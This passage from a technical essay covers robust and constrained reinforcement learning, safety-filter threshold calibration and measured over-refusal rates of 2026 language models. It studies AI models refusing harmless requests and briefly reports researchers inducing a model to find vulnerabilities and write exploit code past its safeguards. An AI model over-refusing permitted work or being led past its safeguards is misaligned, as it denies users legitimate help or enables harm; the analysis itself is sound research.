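Simulations can make a planner look safer than it is. Trautman and Patel found that one version of the joint model had no collisions in a crowd simulator but was unsafe in 17% of runs on data recorded from real pedestrians. The rate was the same for a planner trained by reinforcement learning, which had also had no collisions in its developers' simulations. They attribute this to simulated people stepping aside too readily. But recorded pedestrians can't react to the robot at all, so the rate among live people might be lower.

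Planning a robot's path on the assumption that people will make way in effect uses them as a second safeguard, so a collision requires both the robot and the person to fail. A pillar that hides them from each other can cause both failures at once. The designer therefore needs to know how often people fail to react in the situations where the robot has made a mistake.

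## Training a policy when rewards and costs are uncertain together

A path planner works out one route at a time, usually from a known law of motion, whereas a policy trained by reinforcement learning has to act well in every state it meets. The policy's designer may have only rough estimates of the rewards, costs and effects of each action. Robust reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the best worst-case performance across the models the designer considers possible. How cautious that policy is depends on whether every part of the model can be at its worst at the same time. Most methods allow this, mainly because it makes the calculation manageable.

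### Working backwards from the worst case

Let U be the uncertainty set, meaning all the models the designer considers possible, and let J(π, M) be the expected total reward of policy π in model M. Robust reinforcement learning solves

maximise over π the minimum over M in U of J(π, M).

For each policy, this finds the model in which the policy does worst, then picks the policy whose worst result is best.

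In a rectangular set, the parts that can each be at their worst regardless of the others are usually states, or pairs of a state and an action. A computer can then work backwards using the robust Bellman recursion,

v(s) = max over a of min over M in U of [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)].

Here v(s) is the value of being in state s, R(s, a) is the reward for action a, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. At each state, the computer needs only the worst local reward and transition probabilities and the values it has already found for the next states.

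Without rectangularity, finding the worst case for a single fixed policy is NP-hard in general. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, prove that rectangular sets are the only ones for which dynamic programming works whatever the rewards are.

The recursion can still run on a set that isn't rectangular, but it solves a different problem. Suppose a drone flies a route in two legs, and a storm can delay it by 10 minutes on either leg but can't reach both, so the longest possible delay is 10 minutes. Working backwards, the recursion finds a worst delay of 10 minutes on the second leg, then adds another 10 for the first. Because it computes a total of 20, it selects a detour that always takes 15 minutes longer, even though the storm can delay the original route by at most 10.

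*Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (Gadot, Derman and colleagues, 2023) proves in general that, when rewards are uncertain, the recursion gives the right answer for the smallest rectangular set that contains the true uncertainty set. In the drone example, that rectangular set includes a storm on both legs.

### A box and a ball

The extra caution can grow quickly with the number of uncertain parts, as in the earlier comparison of a box of errors with a ball. If a policy collects n rewards and each estimate may be too high by up to α, the largest total error in the box is nα. In a ball of radius α, where the squares of the errors add up to at most α², the largest total error is α√n. With 100 rewards and an α of 1, the largest total error is 100 in the box and 10 in the ball.

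Comparing a box and a ball of equal radius overstates the ball's advantage, because the ball covers much less of the space and may not contain the true errors. Suppose the 100 errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the designer wants each set to contain all of them with 98% probability. The box must extend 3.72 in each direction, which gives a largest total of 372. The ball needs a radius of 11.45, which gives a largest total of about 115. The ball therefore reduces the allowance by about two thirds, compared with nine tenths when the radii are equal.

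The earlier warning about shared causes applies here too. If all 100 errors are identical, the same ball contains them only about 75% of the time, while the box contains them more than 99.9% of the time. A designer who knows the correlations could stretch the ball in the directions where errors tend to coincide.

### A penalty for returning to the same place

Gadot and colleagues worked out exactly what the worst rewards look like when the uncertainty set is a ball. Let d(s, a) be the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. If R₀ is the estimated reward, the worst reward in the ball is

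R₀(s, a) − α (d(s, a)/‖d‖_q)^(q−1), where ‖d‖_q = (Σ d(s, a)^q)^(1/q).

The policy's total reward then falls by α‖d‖_q, where q depends on the shape of the ball and equals 2 for a round ball.

For example, suppose a policy visits one state–action pair three times and another four times, so ‖d‖₂ is √(3² + 4²), or 5. In a round ball, the worst rewards are 0.6α lower for the first pair and 0.8α lower for the second, and the total loss is 3 × 0.6α + 4 × 0.8α, or 5α. In a box, both rewards can be α lower at once, so the loss is 7α.

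| Visits | Loss with a box | Loss with a round ball |
|---|---|---|
| One pair 3 times, another 4 times | 7α | 5α |
| 100 pairs, once each | 100α | 10α |
| One pair, 100 times | 100α | 100α |

Training against the ball therefore favours policies that spread their visits, which limits the effect of any single wrong estimate. If all policies make the same total number of visits, a box with the same α everywhere lowers every policy's estimated return by the same amount, so it doesn't change which policy is best. The box's excess caution matters when the designer compares the estimate with a fixed requirement or with an option whose rewards are better known.

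The rectangular method that Gadot and colleagues tested falls between these two cases, with a separate ball for each state. It encourages the policy to vary its actions within each state, whether or not this helps overall. The test problems had 5, 10 or 15 states and five actions. After training, the researchers drew 1,000 sets of rewards with correlated errors that were not built into either method, and averaged the worst 5% of results. Policies trained with a single ball did better in these worst cases, and their results depended less on the choice of radius. The researchers tried a range of radii, which matters because the rectangular set is larger than the single ball at any given radius.

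They also tested the method on two standard control tasks, driving an underpowered car up a hill and making a four-legged robot walk. Each task penalised the policy in a certain range of actions or positions, and the researchers changed that range after training. When the change was large, the method did better than both ordinary training and training on many randomly altered rewards. Neither test compared the method with a rectangular one, so the results are evidence that the method is robust, but not that rectangular sets cause excess caution.

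The formula covers only uncertain rewards. Uncertain transitions make the problem much harder, because one wrong probability also changes how often the policy reaches every later state.

### When a few factors drive every transition

Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, proposed a way to link uncertain transitions. They assume that a small number of shared factors, such as a patient's genetics or age, drive the transitions from every state. The probabilities of the next state are then

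P(s′ | s, a) = u₁(s, a) w₁(s′) + … + uᵣ(s, a) wᵣ(s′).

Each factor wᵢ is an uncertain probability distribution over next states. The weights uᵢ(s, a) are known and add up to 1. If the designer misjudges one factor, the error affects every state where that factor has nonzero weight. The factors can vary separately, which keeps the problem manageable.

One test problem was deciding when to repair a deteriorating machine. It had ten states, two actions and 12 factors. The other was choosing how strong a dose to give a patient. It had six states (five states of health, plus death), three doses and eight factors. The table shows the results when each uncertain probability could be wrong by up to 0.09. The researchers scaled the scores so that the best policy for the estimated model earns 100 in that model.

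| Policy and test | Machine, factors | Machine, rectangular | Patient, factors | Patient, rectangular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-robust policy, worst model | 90.0 | 85.5 | 35.6 | 31.5 |
| Robust policy, worst model | 90.0 | 86.6 | 36.6 | 38.7 |
| Robust policy, estimated model | 100.0 | 97.8 | 92.9 | 89.6 |
| Robust policy, random models with shared factors | 99.9 | 97.7 | 91.3 | 87.3 |
| Robust policy, random models with separate errors | 97.6 | 95.8 | 73.8 | 64.9 |

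In the machine problem, the robust policy for the factor set was the same as the non-robust policy, so robustness did not reduce performance. The policy for the rectangular set performed about 2% worse in the estimated model. In the patient problem, the factor policy averaged 4 points better in random models with shared factors and 9 points better in those with separate errors.

These results favour the factor model, but they don't show that linking the states caused the improvement. The worst-case rows use a different set of models for each method, and neither set contains the other. Performance on random models is also weak evidence about worst cases, which the rectangular policy was designed to handle.

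Grand-Clément and colleagues later found a more basic problem, which is that the links between states don't affect a policy's worst case if rewards don't depend on the next state. The policy's worst result over a factor set is then the same as over the smallest rectangular set containing it. Any advantage in these tests must therefore come from the range of errors that each set allows within a state.

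This is because the same outcomes are bad for every state. If death is the worst next state for a patient, the worst version of a factor makes death as likely as possible. That version is worst for every state that uses the factor, so all the states can be at their worst together. Perfect dependence therefore gives the same worst case as no restriction, just as it does for the total of two quantities that always rise and fall together. The storm is different because a delay on one leg rules out a delay on the other. Links between errors reduce the worst case only if they prevent some of the bad outcomes from happening together.

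### Separate worst cases for rewards and costs

A reward and a cost may be at their worst under different conditions. Suppose a drone can take an open route or a sheltered one. On the open route, a headwind slows the drone, which reduces its reward to 6 and gives an expected collision cost of 1. A tailwind raises the reward to 10 but makes stopping harder, which raises the cost to 3. The sheltered route has a reward of 5 and a cost of 1 in either wind.

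If the designer takes the worst reward and the worst cost separately, the open route has a reward of 6 and a cost of 3, but no single wind condition produces both. Whether this matters depends on how the designer uses the two numbers. Suppose the designer subtracts two points for each unit of cost.

| Route | Score in a headwind | Score in a tailwind | Score from separate worst cases |
|---|---|---|---|
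| Open | 6 − 2 = 4 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 6 − 6 = 0 |
| Sheltered | 5 − 2 = 3 | 5 − 2 = 3 | 5 − 2 = 3 |

The separate worst cases favour the sheltered route, although the open one scores higher in both winds.

A fixed limit on cost doesn't have this problem. If the cost must not exceed 2, the open route breaks the limit in a tailwind, and the designer is right to reject it however high its reward. Several limits hold in every possible model exactly when each one holds in its own worst model. Using separate worst cases therefore makes the limits no stricter, provided the designer wants them to hold in every model.

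Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, study this form of the problem, in which the reward and each constraint have their own worst model. Many algorithms for constrained reinforcement learning replace the limits with weighted penalties and adjust the weights during training. When the model is known, the right weights usually give the same best value as the original limits, a property called strong duality. Ma and colleagues prove that strong duality can fail when the model is uncertain, using an example with only two states and two actions. An algorithm that relies on penalty weights may therefore miss the best policy that meets the limits, though they note that it could still find that policy even when strong duality fails.

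Their own algorithm enforces the limits directly, without penalty weights. It builds on CRPO, an earlier method that improves the reward while all the limits hold and otherwise tries to correct a violation. In tests on a grid world and the hill-climbing car, the new algorithm stayed within its limits in the worst model, while CRPO, which ignores model uncertainty, could break them. The new algorithm still assigns separate worst models to the reward and the costs, but unlike the calculation in the table above, it doesn't add the two results.

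Trained policies can also be too cautious because of how they learn to predict costs. Many methods train a safety critic, a neural network that estimates the future cost of each action. Some designers raise all of its estimates to avoid underestimates. According to *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026), this often blurs the difference between safe and dangerous actions, and the policy then learns less from the estimates.

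Their alternative adds most caution where the critic is unsure and the predicted cost is above average. In six simulated control tasks, it earned more reward than the uniformly cautious critic in four and had a lower cost in five. In one task, where a simulated car had to press buttons among many hazards, the reward rose from 6.45 to 7.69 and the cost fell from 6.49 to 6.32. Many of the differences are small compared with the spread of the results. The method doesn't model any dependence between reward errors and cost errors, so its gains suggest that some excess caution comes from putting margins in the wrong places.

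### Comparing a new policy with the old one

Designers often already have a policy in use and want to be sure a new one is no worse. The usual test compares the new policy's worst possible result with the old policy's best possible result. This is safe, but it can reject a policy that is certain to be better.

*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) gives an example with one well-understood state and one uncertain state. The old policy makes a small mistake in the first state and acts correctly in the second. The new policy corrects the mistake and is otherwise the same.

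| Policy | Return in the bad model | Return in the good model |
|---|---|---|
| Old | −10 | 10 |
| New | −9 | 11 |
| Gain | 1 | 1 |

The usual test compares −9 with 10 and rejects the new policy, which is in fact the best available. The old policy would fail the same test against itself, because −10 is less than 10. Petrik and colleagues instead evaluate both policies in the same model and look for the policy with the largest guaranteed gain:

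maximise over π the minimum over M in U of [J(π, M) − J(π_B, M)],

where π_B is the old policy, or baseline. The uncertainty that affects both policies now cancels, much as a misread prompt affects two drafts equally. The designer doesn't have to estimate any correlation, because both policies will face the same world whichever model turns out to be right.

The best policy may choose between actions at random. Suppose there are two possible models and two new actions. One action gains 1 point over the baseline in the first model and nothing in the second, and the other does the reverse. Neither action alone guarantees an improvement, but choosing between them with a coin toss guarantees an average gain of half a point, whichever model is correct.

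The drawback is that finding the policy with the largest guaranteed gain is NP-hard, even when the uncertainty set is rectangular, as Petrik and colleagues prove. Even finding the worst model for one given policy is NP-hard. That model has to be bad for the new policy and good for the old one, and a change in one state can affect both, so the computer can't search for the worst case one state at a time.

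The problem becomes manageable if the designer knows exactly what happens when the old policy acts. Petrik and colleagues use this in an approximate method that ignores error in the transitions following the old policy's actions. This is often reasonable because most of the data come from running the old policy. But if those data are scarce or out of date, the true model may lie outside the smaller set of models the method considers, and the guarantee no longer holds.

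They tested the approximate method on a simulated website, where the policy chose how to interact with customers, and on a battery that bought and sold electricity. When there was little data on the website problem, the method improved on the baseline much more than the usual test did, because it changed the policy only in states that the data covered well. Trusting the estimated model completely could produce a policy much worse than the baseline. On the battery problem, the approximate method had the best average results over five runs in most cases.

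A policy can be guaranteed to improve on the baseline and still break a safety limit. The new policy in the table can still return −9, and if the limit is −5, both policies break it in the bad model. The comparison is useful for deciding whether to replace a system that is already acceptable.

### The chance that an action does worse than its alternative

Even when two policies face the same world, their results can depend on luck and on differences between people, so a treatment that works better on average may still leave some patients worse off. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) illustrates this with four patients who can each have surgery or medication at two stages. Surgery at both stages gives the best total outcome, 30, but leaves patients worse off than medication would have in half of the cases. Surgery at only the first stage gives a total of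 29 and reduces that share to a quarter.

They define the harm rate as the probability that an action leads to a worse outcome than a reference action would have for the same person. Suppose the two outcomes have means r₁ and r₀ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₀, with the subscript 0 for the reference action. If the outcomes are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the harm rate is

Φ((r₀ − r₁)/√(σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀)).

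The denominator is the standard deviation of a difference, so a positive correlation makes it smaller. For an action with a mean gain of 1 and both standard deviations equal to 1, the harm rate is Φ(−1/√2), or 24%, at a correlation of 0 and Φ(−1/√0.4), or 5.7%, at a correlation of 0.8. A designer who allows a harm rate of up to 10% and assumes independence would reject this action even if the true rate is 5.7%.

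We can't tell from the data which figure is right, because each patient receives one treatment at a time and no one sees what the other would have done for the same patient at the same moment. Even a very large randomised trial could measure both means and both standard deviations accurately without revealing ρ. The same problem arises with a chatbot that either answers a question or refuses it.

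A designer can also set the correlation without meaning to. In one common model, the outcome is an average for the chosen action plus random noise, and the noise is the same whichever action the system takes. Li and colleagues show that this implies a correlation of 1. If the standard deviations are also equal, any action that is better on average has a harm rate of zero.

They recommend trying a range of correlations, and did this using simulated records of 8,916 HIV patients over 60 months. Their method subtracts from each outcome a penalty proportional to the estimated harm rate. A policy trained without the penalty had an average outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 26.8%.

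| Assumed correlation | Outcome, low penalty | Harm rate, low penalty | Outcome, high penalty | Harm rate, high penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.32 | 12.2% | 5.10 | 6.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.32 | 12.6% | 4.90 | 6.5% |
| 1 | 5.70 | 13.0% | 5.07 | 7.7% |

The penalty cut the estimated harm rate by at least half at every correlation and reduced the outcome by 6% to 19%. The choice of correlation seems to matter little here, but the test is weak because the harm rate of the policy trained without a penalty is 26.8% at all three correlations, although the formula makes it depend on ρ. The results therefore show how the assumed correlation affects training, but not how much the actual harm could vary.

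The possible variation is large for the action with a mean gain of 1. The next table also gives the mean gain needed to keep the harm rate at 10%. In the last row, each outcome is still normal on its own, but the two need not be jointly normal and can depend on each other in any way.

| Dependence between the two outcomes | Harm rate at a mean gain of 1 | Mean gain needed for a 10% harm rate |
|---|---|---|
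| Correlation of 0.8 | 5.7% | 0.81 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 15.9% | 1.28 |
| Correlation of 0 | 24.0% | 1.81 |
| Correlation of −1 | 30.9% | 2.56 |
| Worst case under any dependence | 61.7% | 3.29 |

Testing correlations between 0 and 1, as in the HIV study, covers only the first part of this range. To get a guarantee without assuming anything about the dependence, a designer has to require a mean gain of 3.29, about four times the gain needed at a correlation of 0.8. More data of the same kind won't reduce that requirement. The designer would need outside knowledge, such as a medical reason to expect that patients who do well on one treatment also do well on the other.

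## Setting limits on a language model and finding the cause of over-refusal

A developer can limit a language model's harm by penalising harmful replies during training and by blocking replies with harm scores above a threshold during use. Assuming independent errors makes the model refuse more only if the developer uses that assumption to set a limit or threshold. The best-known training methods have a single harm limit, so there are no separate limits to combine. Filters with several thresholds could have this problem, but the published evidence on over-refusal points mainly to other causes, including developers' deliberate choices.

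### A single limit in training

Most chatbots learn through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains them to write replies that a reward model scores highly. In Safe RLHF, the 2023 method mentioned earlier, Dai and colleagues trained a reward model r on people's judgements of helpfulness and a cost model C on separate judgements of harmlessness. The chatbot then learned to

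maximise E[r(x, y)], subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ 0,

where x is a prompt and y is the chatbot's reply. All kinds of harm go into one cost, so the developer sets only one limit. The method leaves no margin for error in the average cost and doesn't guarantee that the finished chatbot meets the limit.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added a margin and a final test.

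1. Divide the prompts into a training set and a test set.
2. Train the chatbot under a stricter limit, which applies to the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation.
3. Run the trained chatbot on the test prompts and calculate an upper bound on its average cost.
4. Accept the chatbot if the bound is at or below the limit. Otherwise return no chatbot, and let the developer decide whether to go back to an earlier one.

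The upper bound in step 3 is

C̄ + t × s/√m,

where C̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the cost over m test prompts. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution and depends on δ, the highest acceptable chance of passing an unsafe chatbot. The guarantee requires the average to be roughly normal and the prompts in use to resemble the test prompts. It also takes the cost model's scores as correct, so it can't detect that model's misreadings.

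In 30 trials with a small model and a δ of 10%, the method never returned an unsafe chatbot. With 95% confidence, this result shows only that the failure rate is below about 9.5%, which is just enough to support the promised 10%. In one run at each of five limits with a larger model, the method met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

The extra margin didn't seem to make the chatbot less helpful. GPT-4 compared the two methods' replies to 100 test prompts and rated the high-confidence version more helpful on 55 and less helpful on 30, and more harmless on 46 and less harmless on 29. These comparisons don't count refusals of harmless prompts, so they don't show whether over-refusal changed.

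The largest margin in this method corrects for reusing prompts during training and is unrelated to dependence between harms. Repeatedly checking the chatbot against the same prompts can make it look safer than it is, so Chittepu and colleagues inflate the margin in step 2. They multiply the standard deviation by 4t/√B + 2t/√m, where B is the number of samples in each training batch. They chose the 4 and the 2 because those values worked well in practice. With batches of 64, 4,000 test prompts and a δ of 10%, the margin would be about 0.69 standard deviations in training but only 0.02 in the final test.

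### Several limits and one confidence budget

A developer who wanted five separate harm limits could split the 10% chance of error equally, giving each test 2%. With 4,000 test prompts, t would rise from 1.28 to 2.05 and the margin from 0.020 to 0.032 standard deviations. The increase is small because each test concerns average harm, which 4,000 prompts measure precisely. With 100 prompts, the margin would rise from 0.13 to 0.21 standard deviations.

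The developer doesn't need to divide the budget. A chatbot that breaks the crime limit has at most a 10% chance of passing the crime test, and the developer will accept it only if it passes all five tests, so its chance of being accepted is also at most 10%. The same is true for the other limits, so each test can keep the full 10%, however the errors are related. Dividing the budget is necessary only if the developer wants all five upper bounds to be correct at once, for example to publish them.

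This budget covers the chance that the test result is wrong for a chatbot, while the allowance ε in earlier sections covers the chance that an individual action breaks a limit. A chatbot can pass the test with near certainty and still write some very harmful replies, because the test limits only the average harm across replies.

### Penalties for uncertain rewards

During training, a chatbot may learn to exploit mistakes in the reward model and earn high scores for poor replies. Many designers therefore train several reward models and lower a reply's score when they disagree. They might use the models' average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three come from one formula,

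r̃ = −β log E[e^(−r/β)],

where the expectation runs over the uncertain reward r. A very large β gives the average and a β near zero gives the lowest score. If the reward has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the formula becomes μ − σ²/(2β).

Suppose eight of ten reward models give a reply a score of 1 and the other two give it −1.

| Rule | Score with β = 1 | Score with β = 0.2 |
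|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Exact formula | 0.18 | −0.68 |
| Average minus variance penalty | 0.24 | −1.18 |
| Lowest score | −1.00 | −1.00 |

With a β of 0.2, the variance penalty pushes the score below the lowest score from any of the ten models. This excess caution comes from assuming a bell curve, and it arises even with a single objective.

Correlated errors among the reward models have the opposite effect. If the correlation is 0.64, the variance among the models' scores is on average only 36% of the true error variance, so a penalty based on it is too small. Taking the lowest score doesn't help when all the models make the same mistake. Hahami and colleagues cite earlier work in which taking the lowest score did worse than a simple average when there were too few models or their errors were correlated.

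The formula covers a single reward, but a designer could apply the variance penalty separately to helpfulness and harm. Suppose the designer scores each reply by helpfulness minus harm, and each estimate has a variance of 1. The two penalties are then based on a total variance of 2, which is correct if the errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the true variance is 1, so the penalties are twice as large as they should be. At a correlation of −0.5, the true variance is 3, so the penalties are too small. A misread prompt could easily cause a negative correlation by raising a good answer's harm score and lowering its helpfulness score.

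### Choosing several thresholds

After training, a developer can still filter replies by comparing each harm score with a threshold. The developer can choose the thresholds with Learn then Test, a general method by Angelopoulos and colleagues.

1. List the combinations of thresholds to consider.
2. Run each combination on a calibration set and measure its average cost under every limit.
3. Reject every combination whose true cost might exceed a limit's budget.
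4. From the remaining combinations, choose the one that performs best overall.

One way to do step 3 is to calculate, for each limit,

p = 1 − Φ((β − L̂)/(σ̂/√n)),

where β now stands for the budget, and L̂ and σ̂ are the mean and standard deviation of the cost over n calibration cases. A small p is strong evidence that the true cost is within the budget.

When a developer tests many combinations, a bad one may pass by luck. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the permitted chance of error among the combinations. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 combinations on 500 cases, with a 4% limit on failures and a 10% overall chance of error. Each combination can then have at most 8 failures, compared with 15 if the developer tested only one.

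This correction is a union bound over combinations of thresholds, not over kinds of harm. Neighbouring combinations block nearly the same replies, so if one passes by luck, the next probably does too, much as a robot that hits a wall at one waypoint usually hits it at the next. The correction can therefore be far too strict even if the errors in the violence and crime scores are independent.

*MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) avoids searching through combinations by ranking the filters by priority. Each filter has a budget for the cost of its own interventions, so if the intervention is a refusal, the budget limits the cost of refusals, not the harm that gets through.

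1. For the first filter, find the lowest threshold that keeps the cost of its refusals within budget on the calibration set.
2. Set aside the replies it refuses. For the next filter, find the lowest threshold that keeps the cost of its additional refusals within its own budget.
3. Continue through the remaining filters.
4. To make the budgets hold for new cases too, add one imaginary case with the highest possible cost, and allow for slightly looser thresholds on the earlier filters when setting the later ones.

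For example, suppose there are 500 calibration cases, every refusal counts as 1 and each filter has a budget of 5%. Without step 4, each filter can refuse 25 cases. With it, each can refuse 24, because (24 + 1)/501 is within the budget and (25 + 1)/501 isn't. The second filter uses its budget only on replies that the first let through, so the method accounts for overlap without estimating a correlation.

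### What the three-limit experiment measured

Joshi and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter chatbot's replies to questions from a public safety dataset, using 500 cases for calibration and 500 for testing. The system had three filters. The first used a combined score for violent crime, weapons and self-harm, the second covered non-violent crime, defamation and privacy, and the third measured the chatbot's uncertainty about its own wording. If any score was above its threshold, the system replied "Sorry, I can't answer that."

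Each budget started at 10% of the highest cost in the calibration set, and the researchers raised one budget at a time to as much as 50%. Across ten random splits of the data, the costs stayed close to their budgets. MultiRisk achieved a better overall score than three versions of Learn then Test, although the researchers show the improvement in graphs rather than as a single number.

The experiment gives no reason to credit any of this improvement to better handling of dependence. Both methods measured costs with all the filters running on the same replies, so both accounted for the overlap. No version of the experiment treated the scores as independent while keeping everything else the same.

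Two other differences could explain the gain. Learn then Test needed the Bonferroni correction, and it gave a stricter guarantee that the budgets would be met with a stated probability, not just on average. To compare the methods, the researchers gave Learn then Test smaller budgets. With a permitted error chance of 5%, for example, their conversion would cut a budget from 10% of the highest cost to about 5.3%.

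The experiment also provides little evidence about over-refusal, because its budgets limit refusals. A method that is too careful about staying within them refuses too few replies. The overall score is the total unhelpfulness of the replies the system sends, so an extra refusal never worsens it.

A smaller simulation shows that scarce data alone can cause caution. It had two independent scores, 20 calibration cases and a budget of 0.23 for each limit. The full method used 0.085 under the first limit and 0 under the second. A simpler version without step 4 exceeded both budgets, using 0.243 and 0.665. The full method left so much unused because it had few cases and had to allow for rare, very large costs.

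### Predicted refusals and actual refusals

Suppose a chatbot has five filters, each of which flags 1% of harmless requests, and it refuses a request if any filter flags it. If the filters flag requests independently, the chatbot refuses 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%, of harmless requests. If all five flag the same requests, it refuses only 1%. In that case, a developer who assumed independence would overestimate the refusal rate almost fivefold, but the assumption wouldn't change which requests the chatbot refuses.

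If the developer instead counts the refusals and finds a rate of 3%, that figure holds however correlated the flags are. With the thresholds fixed, more overlap between the flags can only reduce refusals. The independence assumption therefore causes over-refusal only if the developer uses it to choose the thresholds.

To show the effect on users, this example reuses the earlier thresholds for five harm limits and a total risk of 2%. It assumes that the violence estimates for harmless requests follow a bell curve whose mean and standard deviation are both 0.10.

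| Basis for the threshold | Highest acceptable estimate | Harmless requests the violence filter refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.235 | 8.9% |
| Correlation of 0.64 | 0.245 | 7.4% |
| Identical errors | 0.295 | 2.6% |

If the true correlation is 0.64, the independence assumption causes about a sixth of this filter's refusals. The rest would remain after the developer corrected the assumption. The exact share depends on how many harmless requests have estimates near the threshold.

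Assuming independence can also lead to too few refusals. Suppose the developer is willing to refuse 4.9% of harmless requests and, on that assumption, lets each filter flag 1%. If the filters all flag the same requests, the chatbot refuses only 1% of harmless requests. The developer could have made every filter stricter and caught more harmful requests without exceeding the 4.9% limit.

### How often models refused harmless requests in 2026

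Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave 7,664 prompts to six models in August 2026. A reply counted as a refusal only if two AI judges from other developers agreed. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each model refused from five sets of harmless prompts that look dangerous. It leaves out prompts that a developer's separate filter blocked.

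| Model | XSTest | PHTest | EvoRefuse | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 6.2 | 15.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 5.7 | 11.9 | 32.8 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 1.6 | 5.7 | 9.9 | 26.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 2.3 | 11.2 | 25.9 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 2.8 | 5.0 | 19.3 | 27.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 7.0 | 15.2 |

The models have almost stopped refusing the prompts in XSTest, which dates from 2023, but newer test sets still cause many refusals.

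For Claude Opus 5, the separate filter matters as much as the model. It blocked 10.4% of prompts, including 517 of the 5,914 harmless ones. On OR-Bench-Hard, the filter blocked 17.4% and the model refused another 6.2%, for a total of 23.6%. The model had no chance to answer the blocked prompts, so the data don't show how many it would have refused. Without the filter, its refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard could be anywhere from 6.2% to 23.6%.

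Models refuse ordinary questions far less often. *HealMed* (2026) tested four models on 400 open-ended medical questions in each of nine languages. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of them, Gemini 3 Flash refused none, and the older GPT-4o refused 0.44%.

Over-refusal is much worse on some specialist topics. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of harmless biology prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%. The test ran 12 harmless prompts five times each, and the rates are exactly what refusing 11 and 5 of the prompts every time would give. The published 95% interval for Opus 4.7, about 82% to 96%, is calculated as if all 60 attempts were independent. Counting only the 12 prompts widens it to about 65% to 99%.

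Developers' own figures are harder to interpret. When Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, it reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes correct alarms, so it is only an upper limit on the share of sessions with a false alarm. Users may also still get an answer when a safeguard triggers, because the older Claude Opus 4.8 takes over the request.

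### Causes other than independence

Deliberate policy is the best documented cause of over-refusal. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its cybersecurity filters to block some requests it knows are probably harmless. It made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, even though it expected the false alarms to frustrate users. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company was "deliberately more conservative" at launch and expected false alarms to decline over time.

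Anthropic then made the filters even stricter. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic, several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. It doesn't give the filter's false-alarm rate. These extra refusals come from a decision about how much risk to accept, so a better estimate of the correlation between errors wouldn't remove them unless that decision also changed.

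Models also learn to react to certain words or phrasings, as *XSTest* and *Refuse without Refusal* suggested earlier. In *RefusalBench*, Amazon Nova Pro refused 0.6% of all the biology prompts in their standard form, but 86.7% under one alternative framing. Only a third of the prompts were from the harmless group, so some of those refusals may have been correct.

Most refusals are also fairly consistent. Jordan repeated each refused prompt four times, leaving out the clearly harmful ones. Depending on the model, only 2% to 15% of those prompts got both refusals and answers, though a looser counting rule raised this to between 22% and 34%. This suggests that chance explains few refusals. The rest could still be close to a threshold, because a filter with a fixed threshold would consistently block a prompt that was only just over it.

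Skewed training data can make a filter overestimate risk even if it uses only one score. Suppose half the examples in its training set are harmful, but only 1% of real requests are. If a particular wording is four times as common in harmful requests as in harmless ones, the filter gives such a request an 80% chance of being harmful. In real use the chance is about 4%. Unless the developer corrects for this difference, the filter will block many harmless requests.

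A shortage of data in some languages might have a similar effect. *HealMed* reports that GPT-4o refused 1.5% of questions in Swahili and 2% in Zulu, but none in English or German. It warns that such differences may also reflect developers' policies.

The last common explanation is that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. Chittepu and colleagues note that models trained to put safety first may become too cautious and refuse to respond. But this conflict doesn't determine exactly how often a model refuses harmless prompts. In Jordan's test, the refusal rates of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 mini differed by less than 3 percentage points on each of three sets of harmful prompts. Yet Gemini refused 27.1% of the harmless prompts in FalseReject, while GPT-5 mini refused 36.7%.

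None of these studies isolates the effect of the independence assumption. They compare models, prompts, filters or training methods, and each comparison changes several things at once. The assumption could still contribute to over-refusal, but these refusal rates are not evidence that it does.

### A test that would isolate the assumption

As a quick first check, a developer could collect the harmless requests that the filters block and see how far each estimate is above its threshold. If the independence assumption lowered a threshold from 0.245 to 0.235, it can explain only the blocked requests with estimates between those two values. A harmless request with an estimate of 0.6 would be blocked at either threshold, so fixing that error requires a better filter.

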